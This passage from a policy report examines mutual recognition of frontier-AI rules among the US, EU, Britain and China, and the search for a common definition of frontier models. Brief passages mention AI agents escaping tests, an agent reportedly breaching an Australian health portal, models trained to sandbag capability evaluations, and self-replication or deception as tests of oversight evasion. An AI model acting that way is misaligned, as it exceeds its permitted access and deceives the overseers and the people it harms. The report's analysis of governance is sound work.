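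None of the three clauses extends to foreign law, perhaps because legislators wrote them with Congress in mind. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses reduce the risk that a court will find that a future federal law implicitly overrides the state law. Giving credit for compliance with European law would not reduce that risk.

Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have given such credit. It would have protected developers from liability for certain disasters they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The bill would also have accepted compliance with another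 state's similar framework.

SB 3444 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a compute cost above $100 million. The difference from the EU's threshold would not have mattered, because a developer only had to accept the European requirements, whether or not they already applied to it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, a day after passing SB 315. The bill's failure is weak evidence that legislators opposed credit for European rules, because the public dispute was about the liability shield. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card."

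### What the AI Act allows

The AI Act provides for mutual recognition only in its rules on high-risk AI systems. The EU's approved assessment bodies examine certain high-risk systems, including some used for biometric identification, before they go on sale. Under Article 39, bodies from a non-EU country can also do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

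General-purpose models do not go through this procedure. The provider assesses its own model and the Commission supervises, so there is no approved body whose work an American laboratory could take over. An agreement under Article 39 would therefore leave the duties for these models unchanged.

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not automatically recognize compliance with foreign law. Until European standards are available, a provider can rely on the code of practice to show that it meets the safety duties. A provider that follows neither the code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance," which the Commission assesses. A company could submit the framework it wrote for California, but the Commission would judge it against the Act and could ask for whatever was missing.

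Article 56 calls for codes of practice to take international approaches into account, but the code does not appear to let a developer replace any of its measures by complying with a foreign law. Its rule on outside evaluators is more flexible. CSIS reports that signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find adequate experts. The rule does not seem to require a European evaluator, so a company could probably use an American team's report if it covered what the code requires.

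The Commission has some political reason to consider recognition. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commission Vice-President Virkkunen believes the US is reaching the same protections through courts and state law. But the Act contains no procedure for formally recognizing American rules for general-purpose models as equivalent.

### The 1998 trade agreement

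The EU and the US have tried mutual recognition before. Their 1998 agreement covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicines and medical devices. It let each side keep its own product rules. A European laboratory could test a product against American rules, and American officials would accept the result. American laboratories could do the same for products going to Europe.

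This avoids the problem of models that only one side regulates, because the laboratory applies the rules of the market where the company wants to sell. An evaluator in California could test the start-up's model against European requirements even though Californian law does not cover the model. Recognition would depend on whether the Commission trusted the evaluator.

That trust was hard to establish. Recognition worked for boats, and for telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility, where laboratories measure things like signal strength against detailed technical standards. In electrical safety, however, the American workplace-safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories through its own procedures, and the EU later suspended that part of the agreement. The part on medical devices never became fully operational.

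Mutual recognition for medicines took two decades. The US and the EU planned to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, which require more judgment than measuring a radio signal. They did not finish comparing their inspection systems within the three years they had allowed. In 2012, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearer authority to rely on foreign inspectors, and the two sides revised the agreement in 2017. The FDA then assessed the EU's members one at a time and recognized the last of them in July 2019.

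Evaluations of frontier models are more like factory inspections than radio tests because they depend on judgment. There is no settled measure of how much a model helps someone make a weapon, and evaluators have to decide whether they have tried hard enough to bring out its abilities. The history of the medicines agreement suggests that regulators can learn to rely on such judgments, but that they first need legal authority and several years to examine each other's work. A model may be out of date by then, but the evaluator's recognition would carry over to the next model.

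### Adequacy decisions on personal data

EU data-protection law allows the EU to recognize another country's protections unilaterally. If the Commission decides that a foreign country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there without extra safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice requires protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, so the foreign law can be worded differently.

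Japan and the EU provide an example of how two governments can deal with a gap between definitions. Japan's list of sensitive personal data did not include sexual orientation or trade-union membership, and some of its protections did not cover data that a company would delete within six months. Japan adopted supplementary rules that closed these gaps for data from the EU and kept its ordinary definitions for all other data. The European Commission and Japan recognized each other's data protection rules in January 2019.

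California could copy this method by requiring developers to assess the risks of models between 10^25 and 10^26 only if they want to offer those models in Europe. It would have less reason to do so than Japan, whose companies gained easier access to European data. A Californian developer can already enter the European market by dealing with the Commission directly.

The arrangements with the US were less stable. The US had no general privacy law, so in 2000 it and the EU set up a voluntary scheme called Safe Harbor. Companies publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission could take action for deception against any that broke the promise. Recognition thus covered companies that had not been subject to comparable American rules.

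The Court of Justice struck down the decision behind Safe Harbor in 2015 and the one behind its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. American intelligence agencies' access to the data was central to both cases, and in the second the court also found that Europeans lacked an adequate remedy in the US. A company could therefore keep all its commitments and still lose recognition because of its government's surveillance powers. A third arrangement began in 2023 and survived a challenge in the EU's General Court in 2025.

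An AI agreement could run into the same difficulty if a national government stopped a company from giving foreign regulators what they needed. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export-control directive in June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Under that order, a state that had promised European evaluators access to a model could have done little to keep its promise.

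### Joint tests by safety institutes

The safety and security institutes have cooperated without agreeing on what a frontier model is. In November 2024, ten members, including the US, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and a tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text. The model is above the EU's threshold and below California's, but the institutes did not have to settle its legal status to test it.

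A second exercise in early 2025 tested two models with publicly available weights in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The testers found that safeguards could be weaker in some languages than in others. They also compared AI models' scores with human scores and found that the AI scores were not always reliable. This matters for recognition because two institutes could run the same test on the same model and report different results.

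The third exercise, later that year, concerned AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on how to test agents than on the scores. The American institute was not on the published list of participants.

The British and American institutes went further in late 2024 by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. This is the best evidence that governments can share technical work on a leading model without a common definition. But neither institute had to make a legal decision based on the results. A regulator that accepted a foreign test in place of its own would also take the blame if the test missed something.

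*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, has called for national AI safety organizations to work together more closely.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying jurisdictions instead of companies or models. A new international organization would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and check whether each jurisdiction met them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting inputs such as specialized chips to those jurisdictions.

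The proposal draws on civil aviation, where the United Nations' aviation agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines. A government can refuse flights from countries that do this badly. Under the proposal, an AI company based in a certified jurisdiction could sell its model in the others without each of them examining it.

Certification would suit governments with different legal systems. One could license developers while another relied on audits, and both could qualify. The import ban would also give reluctant governments a commercial reason to join, which an ordinary recognition agreement would not.

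However, inspectors could not judge how well a government supervises models without knowing which models it must supervise. If the minimum standard covered models above 10^25, California would fail for the same reason that it cannot offer the start-up a recognized assessment. If it covered only models above 10^26, the EU would have to either accept models that it now regulates but their certified home jurisdictions do not, or keep a separate check for them. The ban would also be difficult to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell from a finished product which AI model helped to design it.

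### The EU and the American states

The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. It also requires them to get Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power, but courts have applied this requirement loosely. In 2014, California linked its carbon market with Quebec's, so companies in each could use emission permits issued by the other. The first Trump administration sued, and a federal judge ruled for California in 2020, though a trial-court ruling does not bind other courts. The arrangement is a working example of mutual recognition between a state and a foreign government.

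A similar deal with the EU would be harder to make because the EU concludes its international agreements with countries and international organizations, and California is neither. Officials could exchange information informally, but that would not release a developer from any duty.

California could add European rules to its equivalence clause without an agreement, although a court might still object that the state was interfering with foreign policy. The change would also attract federal attention. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order created a task force whose sole responsibility is to challenge state AI laws.

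A sensible California clause would accept only part of what a developer does to comply with European law. The developer could publish a version of its European risk assessment and send California copies of its European incident reports, as New York requires for federal incident reports. It would still have to report deception by its models within California's deadlines and assess the risks of internal use, because complying with European law might not cover either. For model (c), this would avoid some duplicate writing and checking.

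The Commission has less to gain from recognizing state law. It can already enforce the AI Act against an American company that offers a model in Europe, and it seems to want answers directly from companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents. The Commission could still accept Californian documents as evidence without a change in the law.

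Mutual recognition may save companies less than the number of laws suggests. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with EU privacy law. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found that companies' published safety frameworks align to a great extent with the EU's code. A company that already uses one framework everywhere would save mainly on paperwork and legal advice.

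### Britain

Britain has no frontier AI law for another government to recognize, and no duty to accept foreign assessments. Foreign regulators can use the AI Security Institute's test results as evidence, but not as proof of compliance.

If Parliament legislates, it could recognize European compliance without waiting for the EU to reciprocate. Britain already does this for many goods. After leaving the EU, it created its own product-safety mark but decided to keep accepting the European one indefinitely, even though the EU does not accept the British mark. A British AI law could likewise treat a model that met the EU's safety duties as meeting British ones. That would spare companies work and let officials concentrate on models the EU does not cover, such as those that companies use only internally.

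### China

China's filing system offers other governments little to recognize. Its tests check for forbidden content, so the Commission could not use a pass to judge whether the underlying model could carry out a cyberattack. Likewise, the Cyberspace Administration could not use a European risk assessment to confirm that a chatbot respected "core socialist values."

Recognition under the 1998 method, in which Chinese laboratories would test against European rules, would avoid this difference in aims. But the most useful tests are also the most secret. Evaluators who measure how much a model helps with biological weapons keep their questions confidential, partly because the questions and good answers could help an attacker. A cyber test may reveal weaknesses in software that both sides use. Each government would worry that the other's evaluators would pass what they learned to their own military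 or intelligence services.

When a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, foreign evaluators can test the model without sharing their questions, which avoids part of this problem. If the weights are unpublished, evaluators need the developer's cooperation, and obtaining the weights might require a license under China's proposed export rules.

Incident reports might be easier to share because they need not include a model's weights or the details of an attack. China and the EU could agree to warn each other when an AI agent escapes a test and reaches computers abroad. Each could still require full reports from its own companies, and neither would have to accept the other's view of which models are dangerous.

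## A common international definition

A common definition would remove the differences between national definitions rather than work around them, as mutual recognition does. Governments have already agreed on several descriptions of the most advanced AI, but all of them are voluntary, so no court has had to apply one to a developer that disagreed.

### Bletchley, Hiroshima and Seoul

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a joint text. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the US and China among those countries. A few days earlier, the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, had agreed on a voluntary code for developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed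 to the promises in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai.

| Text | What it covers | Narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | Included if it could cause harm |
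| Hiroshima code | "The most advanced AI systems," with foundation models and generative AI as examples | Not mentioned |
| Seoul commitments | Highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Not included |

The Bletchley and Seoul texts differ by one word, "today's", which could matter a great deal in a law. If "today's" in the Bletchley text means November 2023, the description now covers every general-purpose model as good as the best of that month, including many far behind the frontier. If it means the day someone applies the text, the description covers only a few models. The Seoul text omits the word, which suggests a moving comparison, but it does not specify whether to compare models at the start of training, at release or after an incident.

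The Bletchley text is also unclear about narrow AI. A model that only designs proteins could cause harm, but the sentence can be read as also requiring it to match the most advanced models, and it is hard to see how anyone would compare a protein-design model with a chatbot.

This vagueness did little harm because nobody had to enforce the texts. The companies at Seoul opted in by signing and promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could base on a model's capabilities, its safeguards or its use. The Bletchley governments left the classification of risks to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks," and the G7 expected each jurisdiction to implement its code differently.

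The Hiroshima process attracted an especially mixed group of organizations. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the AI policy research group CAIDP, lists OpenAI, Google and Fayston Preparatory School among the first to publish reports under the process in April 2025. The school's report was not necessarily a mistake, because the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* also address organizations that use advanced AI. But a regulator could not base a system of inspections on such a broad category.

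None of the three texts specifies the tests or the date a court should use to compare a model with the most advanced ones. A model might equal the best in the world at programming but be well behind in biology. A company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would argue that such a model does not match the most advanced ones, and the regulator would argue that it does. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has nearly the same wording as the Seoul text, but the AI Act also presumes that models above a compute threshold meet the definition, and it has a regulator decide doubtful cases.

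The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, said the Bletchley signatories had not agreed on criteria for identifying high-risk systems, and proposed a common threshold of 10^25 operations. Governments did not adopt a common threshold at the Seoul summit. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Government, was agreed by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China. Ministers planned to develop proposals on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The French summit also produced no common threshold, and neither the US nor Britain signed its main statement.

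### The OECD's definition of an AI system

Governments have had more success agreeing on a definition of a much broader term, "AI system". In 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, defined it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The US Congress used almost the same words in a 2020 law on AI research, and Biden's 2023 executive order relied on that law's definition.

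The OECD's members revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. Under the new version, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the examples of outputs include "content," which makes clear that generative AI is covered. EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act at the time. The European Commission's first draft had defined AI by listing programming techniques in an annex, but the final Act follows the OECD's wording with small changes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, Colorado's 2024 AI law and the definition of an AI model in California's SB 53 do the same. The EU and California therefore agree fairly closely on what AI is, but they disagree about which models are at the frontier.

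Timing helped the definition spread, as it later helped California's definition of a frontier model spread to New York and Illinois. Companies also had little reason to fight over the broad term, because it creates few duties by itself. An email spam filter is an AI system under the EU's AI Act, but its developer has almost no duties, since the expensive ones depend on narrower categories that each legislature writes for itself. A frontier definition, by contrast, directly determines which of a few rival companies must pay for risk assessments.

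Jurisdictions that use the same words can also interpret them differently. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system, but they do not bind California courts.

Banking regulation shows that governments can agree on a small group of companies that should face costly extra duties. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, has published a list of global systemically important banks. The first list named 29. Regulators score each bank on its size, complexity, cross-border business and links with other institutions, and on how hard it would be to replace. National authorities then require the listed banks to hold extra capital, though the Board, whose members include both the US and China, cannot compel them to do so.

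Conditions for a common definition were more favorable in banking. The 2008 crisis had just cost governments enormous sums, and bank supervisors already had legal access to the accounts they needed. Most governments cannot demand comparable information from AI developers. A model's position among its rivals can also change within weeks, faster than a bank's balance sheet usually does.

If the OECD or a similar body agreed on a threshold for frontier models, California's annual review would have to consider it, and the European Commission and South Korea's government could adopt it themselves. China is not an OECD member, so its officials would probably want a different forum.

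### What each design would require

Governments could base a common definition on training compute, on capability tests, on a list of names, or on one practical purpose such as warning each other about incidents. Some of these designs fit the existing regimes better than others.

| Design | EU | US | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared compute threshold | The Commission could change the number by delegated act | State legislatures would have to amend their laws, unless Congress overrode them | Parliament would need to legislate | A threshold of 10^26 would match the draft export rules but not the filing system |
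| Capability standard | The Commission could add benchmarks to Article 51 | States would have to replace or supplement their compute tests | Close to how the AI Security Institute works | Officials could add tests to filing, but unreleased models would need a new rule |
| Named list | Resembles designation, which applies to models | Resembles the White House accord, which is voluntary | Resembles Labour's promise to regulate a "handful of companies" | Would need a new rule, because filing applies to services |
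| Definition for incident warnings | Serious-incident reports could supply some information | State reports could supply some, but there is no federal duty to report | The proposed changes to the cyber bill could supply some | Officials could send warnings without changing the filing system |

### A shared compute threshold

A compute threshold is easy to write, but governments would also need to agree on how to count compute. Otherwise, a model near the threshold could be covered in one country and not in another. Developers could still use distillation to avoid the threshold.

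A developer's own government can demand its training records, but a foreign government has to look for indirect evidence, such as chip purchases or a data center's power consumption. Covered training runs get harder to detect as the threshold falls. A cluster of 20,000 A100 chips would need half a year to perform 10^26 operations, but less than three weeks to perform 10^25. A developer could also complete the smaller run in six months with 2,000 chips, which would be easier to hide. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them for either run.

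Whether a threshold is fair to different countries depends on where it is set and what it requires. No released Chinese model appears to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a reporting duty at that level would for now fall mainly on American companies. At 10^25, it would also cover China's largest training runs and probably some models from Mistral, which has far less money than its American competitors. If the agreement banned larger training runs instead of requiring reports on them, developers outside the United States would have more reason to object, because American companies would keep the models they had already trained while others could not use the same amount of compute to catch up.

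### A capability standard with agreed tests

Under a capability standard, a distilled model that performed as well as its parent would get the same classification. Governments could compare models with the best available, as the EU does, or set fixed tests of what a model can do. The Seoul ministerial statement, in a copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, offers a starting point for fixed tests because it associates severe risk with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. Evaluators could test part of this by having a model try to copy itself to another server.

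The result would depend heavily on the evaluators' access to the model. A developer could submit a weaker version, or train the model to fail the test or refuse to take part. To detect this, evaluators might need the model's weights and permission to fine-tune it. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to give these to an American institute, as would an American company to a Chinese institute. The standard would therefore be easiest to verify for models with published weights.

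Only a few countries have institutes that can do this work. The others would have to trust results from countries whose own companies lead the market. A fixed test would also cover more developers each year as training methods improved, and many of them would be in countries that had no part in choosing the test. The tests would need regular revision, so governments would have to agree on both the first version and who revises it.

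### A named list

Anyone can check whether a company is on a list. The US government came close to using such a list on September 29, 2026, when Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signatures establish whom the accord covers, so it does not need to define a frontier model for that purpose. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is legally unenforceable, and companies that did not sign have no obligations under it.

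The Seoul commitments show how a list of companies can become outdated. Inflection AI signed them two months after Microsoft hired away most of its staff. The original list did not include DeepSeek, whose models came close to those of the leading American companies within a year. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists more companies that have joined since, but a company is added only if it volunteers.

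A binding list would need a rule for adding companies without their consent, and it would have to include affiliates, as California does. American legislators can name companies in a statute, as Congress did in 2024 when it required the sale of TikTok and named both the app and its owner, ByteDance. A federal appeals court rejected their argument that the law unconstitutionally punished them. Diplomacy might be a bigger obstacle. The US would want the list to include DeepSeek and Alibaba, China would insist on every leading American company, and each would have an interest in keeping its own developers off.

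Bank regulators limit this kind of bargaining by calculating scores first and leaving little room for judgment. Officials could draw up an AI list the same way, using compute, benchmark results and number of users. The list would have the weaknesses of those measures, but officials could correct an obvious omission by adding a name.

### A definition for incident warnings

The US and China are working on a narrower problem. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a channel for communicating about serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from a Greek technology site, noted that the two governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

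They could settle both points without defining a frontier model. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several experts on what might lead to a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, suggests unauthorized access by an AI agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese software site and damaged nothing, the US would warn China under Triolo's test but might not have to under Chan's.

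Either test would cover the distilled model that performs as well as a frontier model but was trained with only 6 × 10^24 operations. If its agents broke into a foreign hospital, it would make no difference how much compute the model was trained with, how much revenue its developer had, or whether the developer had released it to the public.

The victim of an attack can often confirm that it happened, but may not know that an AI agent was responsible or which company was running it. A government that does know could stay silent or claim to be still investigating, and would be most tempted to do so if one of its own agencies had launched the attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and a warning channel is better suited to accidents.

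Triolo points out that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The US currently has only state laws. Under California's normal 15-day deadline, a company could wait two weeks after its AI agents entered a Chinese network before informing the state, which would then have to tell the federal government. To get prompt warnings, the federal government would need its own reporting rule or voluntary cooperation from the companies.

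The warning channel would treat the US and China equally but leave out every other country. VOA also reports that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. The channel would not have helped Australia. Governments could open it to more countries later, which would be easier if its definition referred to the incident rather than to an American or Chinese law.

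### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have argued over a definition for much longer in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human choosing each one. The talks take place under a conventional weapons treaty with 128 parties, and decisions require consensus. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the US, Russia and others opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient.

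In 2025 the chair of the expert group proposed describing autonomous weapons as systems that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Some delegations wanted to add "identify." A weapon would then have to perform all three functions to be covered, and a government could argue that its drone was outside the description because an operator had identified the targets.

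The chair restored "identify" in the next version but added a paragraph to keep the word from narrowing the class, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December working draft, therefore described an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The chair was still suggesting changes to the paragraph on August 31, 2026, four days before the group finished, according to the list of documents from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

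The group then reached agreement. In a transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explains that the text the group was about to adopt depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its intended purpose. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. The chair also distinguishes between a particular formation that military personnel have chosen and a category of targets from which the weapon itself selects. A drone sent to find and destroy any tank in an area would therefore be covered, while a missile fired at one chosen column of tanks might not be.

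All parties accepted the report on September 4, but this did not lead to negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. On November 21 the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Negotiators had argued for hours that night over a few words, as InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026) reports, and Russian objections to the rules of procedure had earlier forced some formal sessions to be cancelled.

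The order of events suggests that the disagreement over wording was mostly a disagreement over binding rules. Russia welcomed the group's agreement on the September report and hoped the conference would endorse it, but said in the same speech that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On the other side, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the July draft's definition "workable and principled" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It objected mainly to the rules, especially the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

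Governments still had a substantive reason to fight over the word "identify", because it could decide which weapons a future rule would restrict. They may also have found the September text easier to accept because it created no obligations. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the description could be revised and that the report was not a step toward a binding instrument. Delegations may reopen the paragraph if treaty negotiations begin.

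Frontier AI differs from autonomous weapons in three ways that make the comparison less useful. Whether a drone can choose its own targets does not depend on what rivals build, whereas a model can cease to be at the frontier because a rival releases a better one. To limit autonomous weapons, governments would have to restrain their own armies, but private companies develop most frontier models, and governments already regulate some of them. Fewer parties would also need to agree, since the US, China, the EU and Britain could settle on a definition among themselves, without a procedure that gives 128 countries a veto.

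### The politics in late 2026

The United States and China do not even use the same name for their dialogue. The White House announced in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*), but its spokesman continued to call the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

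The difference has not stopped the talks. The two leaders had agreed to hold them in Beijing in May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Officials can do that without agreeing on which models are advanced, since each side can choose its own examples.

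The term "superintelligence" could be ambiguous in a legal text, however. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while the private member's bill in the British Parliament uses "superintelligence" for systems able to overpower the authorities. Depending on the meaning used, a treaty on superintelligence could apply to nearly every AI product or to none that exists.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation meant to control superintelligence and would not allow it. On November 20, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's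 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The American government was unwilling to start negotiating a law based on that principle, and the Geneva conference ended on November 21 without a mandate for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

Trump's opposition makes it unlikely that the US will soon join an agreement that imposes a compute threshold or a capability standard on American companies. Congress may become more interested. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 midterm elections. But a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Trump could veto a federal frontier law. Relations with China could also worsen. An analyst quoted by CNA believes that Trump has less room after the midterms to deliver what he promised Xi. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened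 its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries.

China would prefer the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to its foreign ministry. A UN process would include countries that have no frontier developer but could suffer from an AI-driven cyberattack. It would take longer than a bilateral deal, particularly if it required consensus.

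Of the four designs, a definition for incident warnings is the most likely to be adopted soon. Trump and Xi have already approved the channel it would serve, and a first version would not require either country to change its law. Developers in Europe or California could not use the definition to determine whether their models were regulated.
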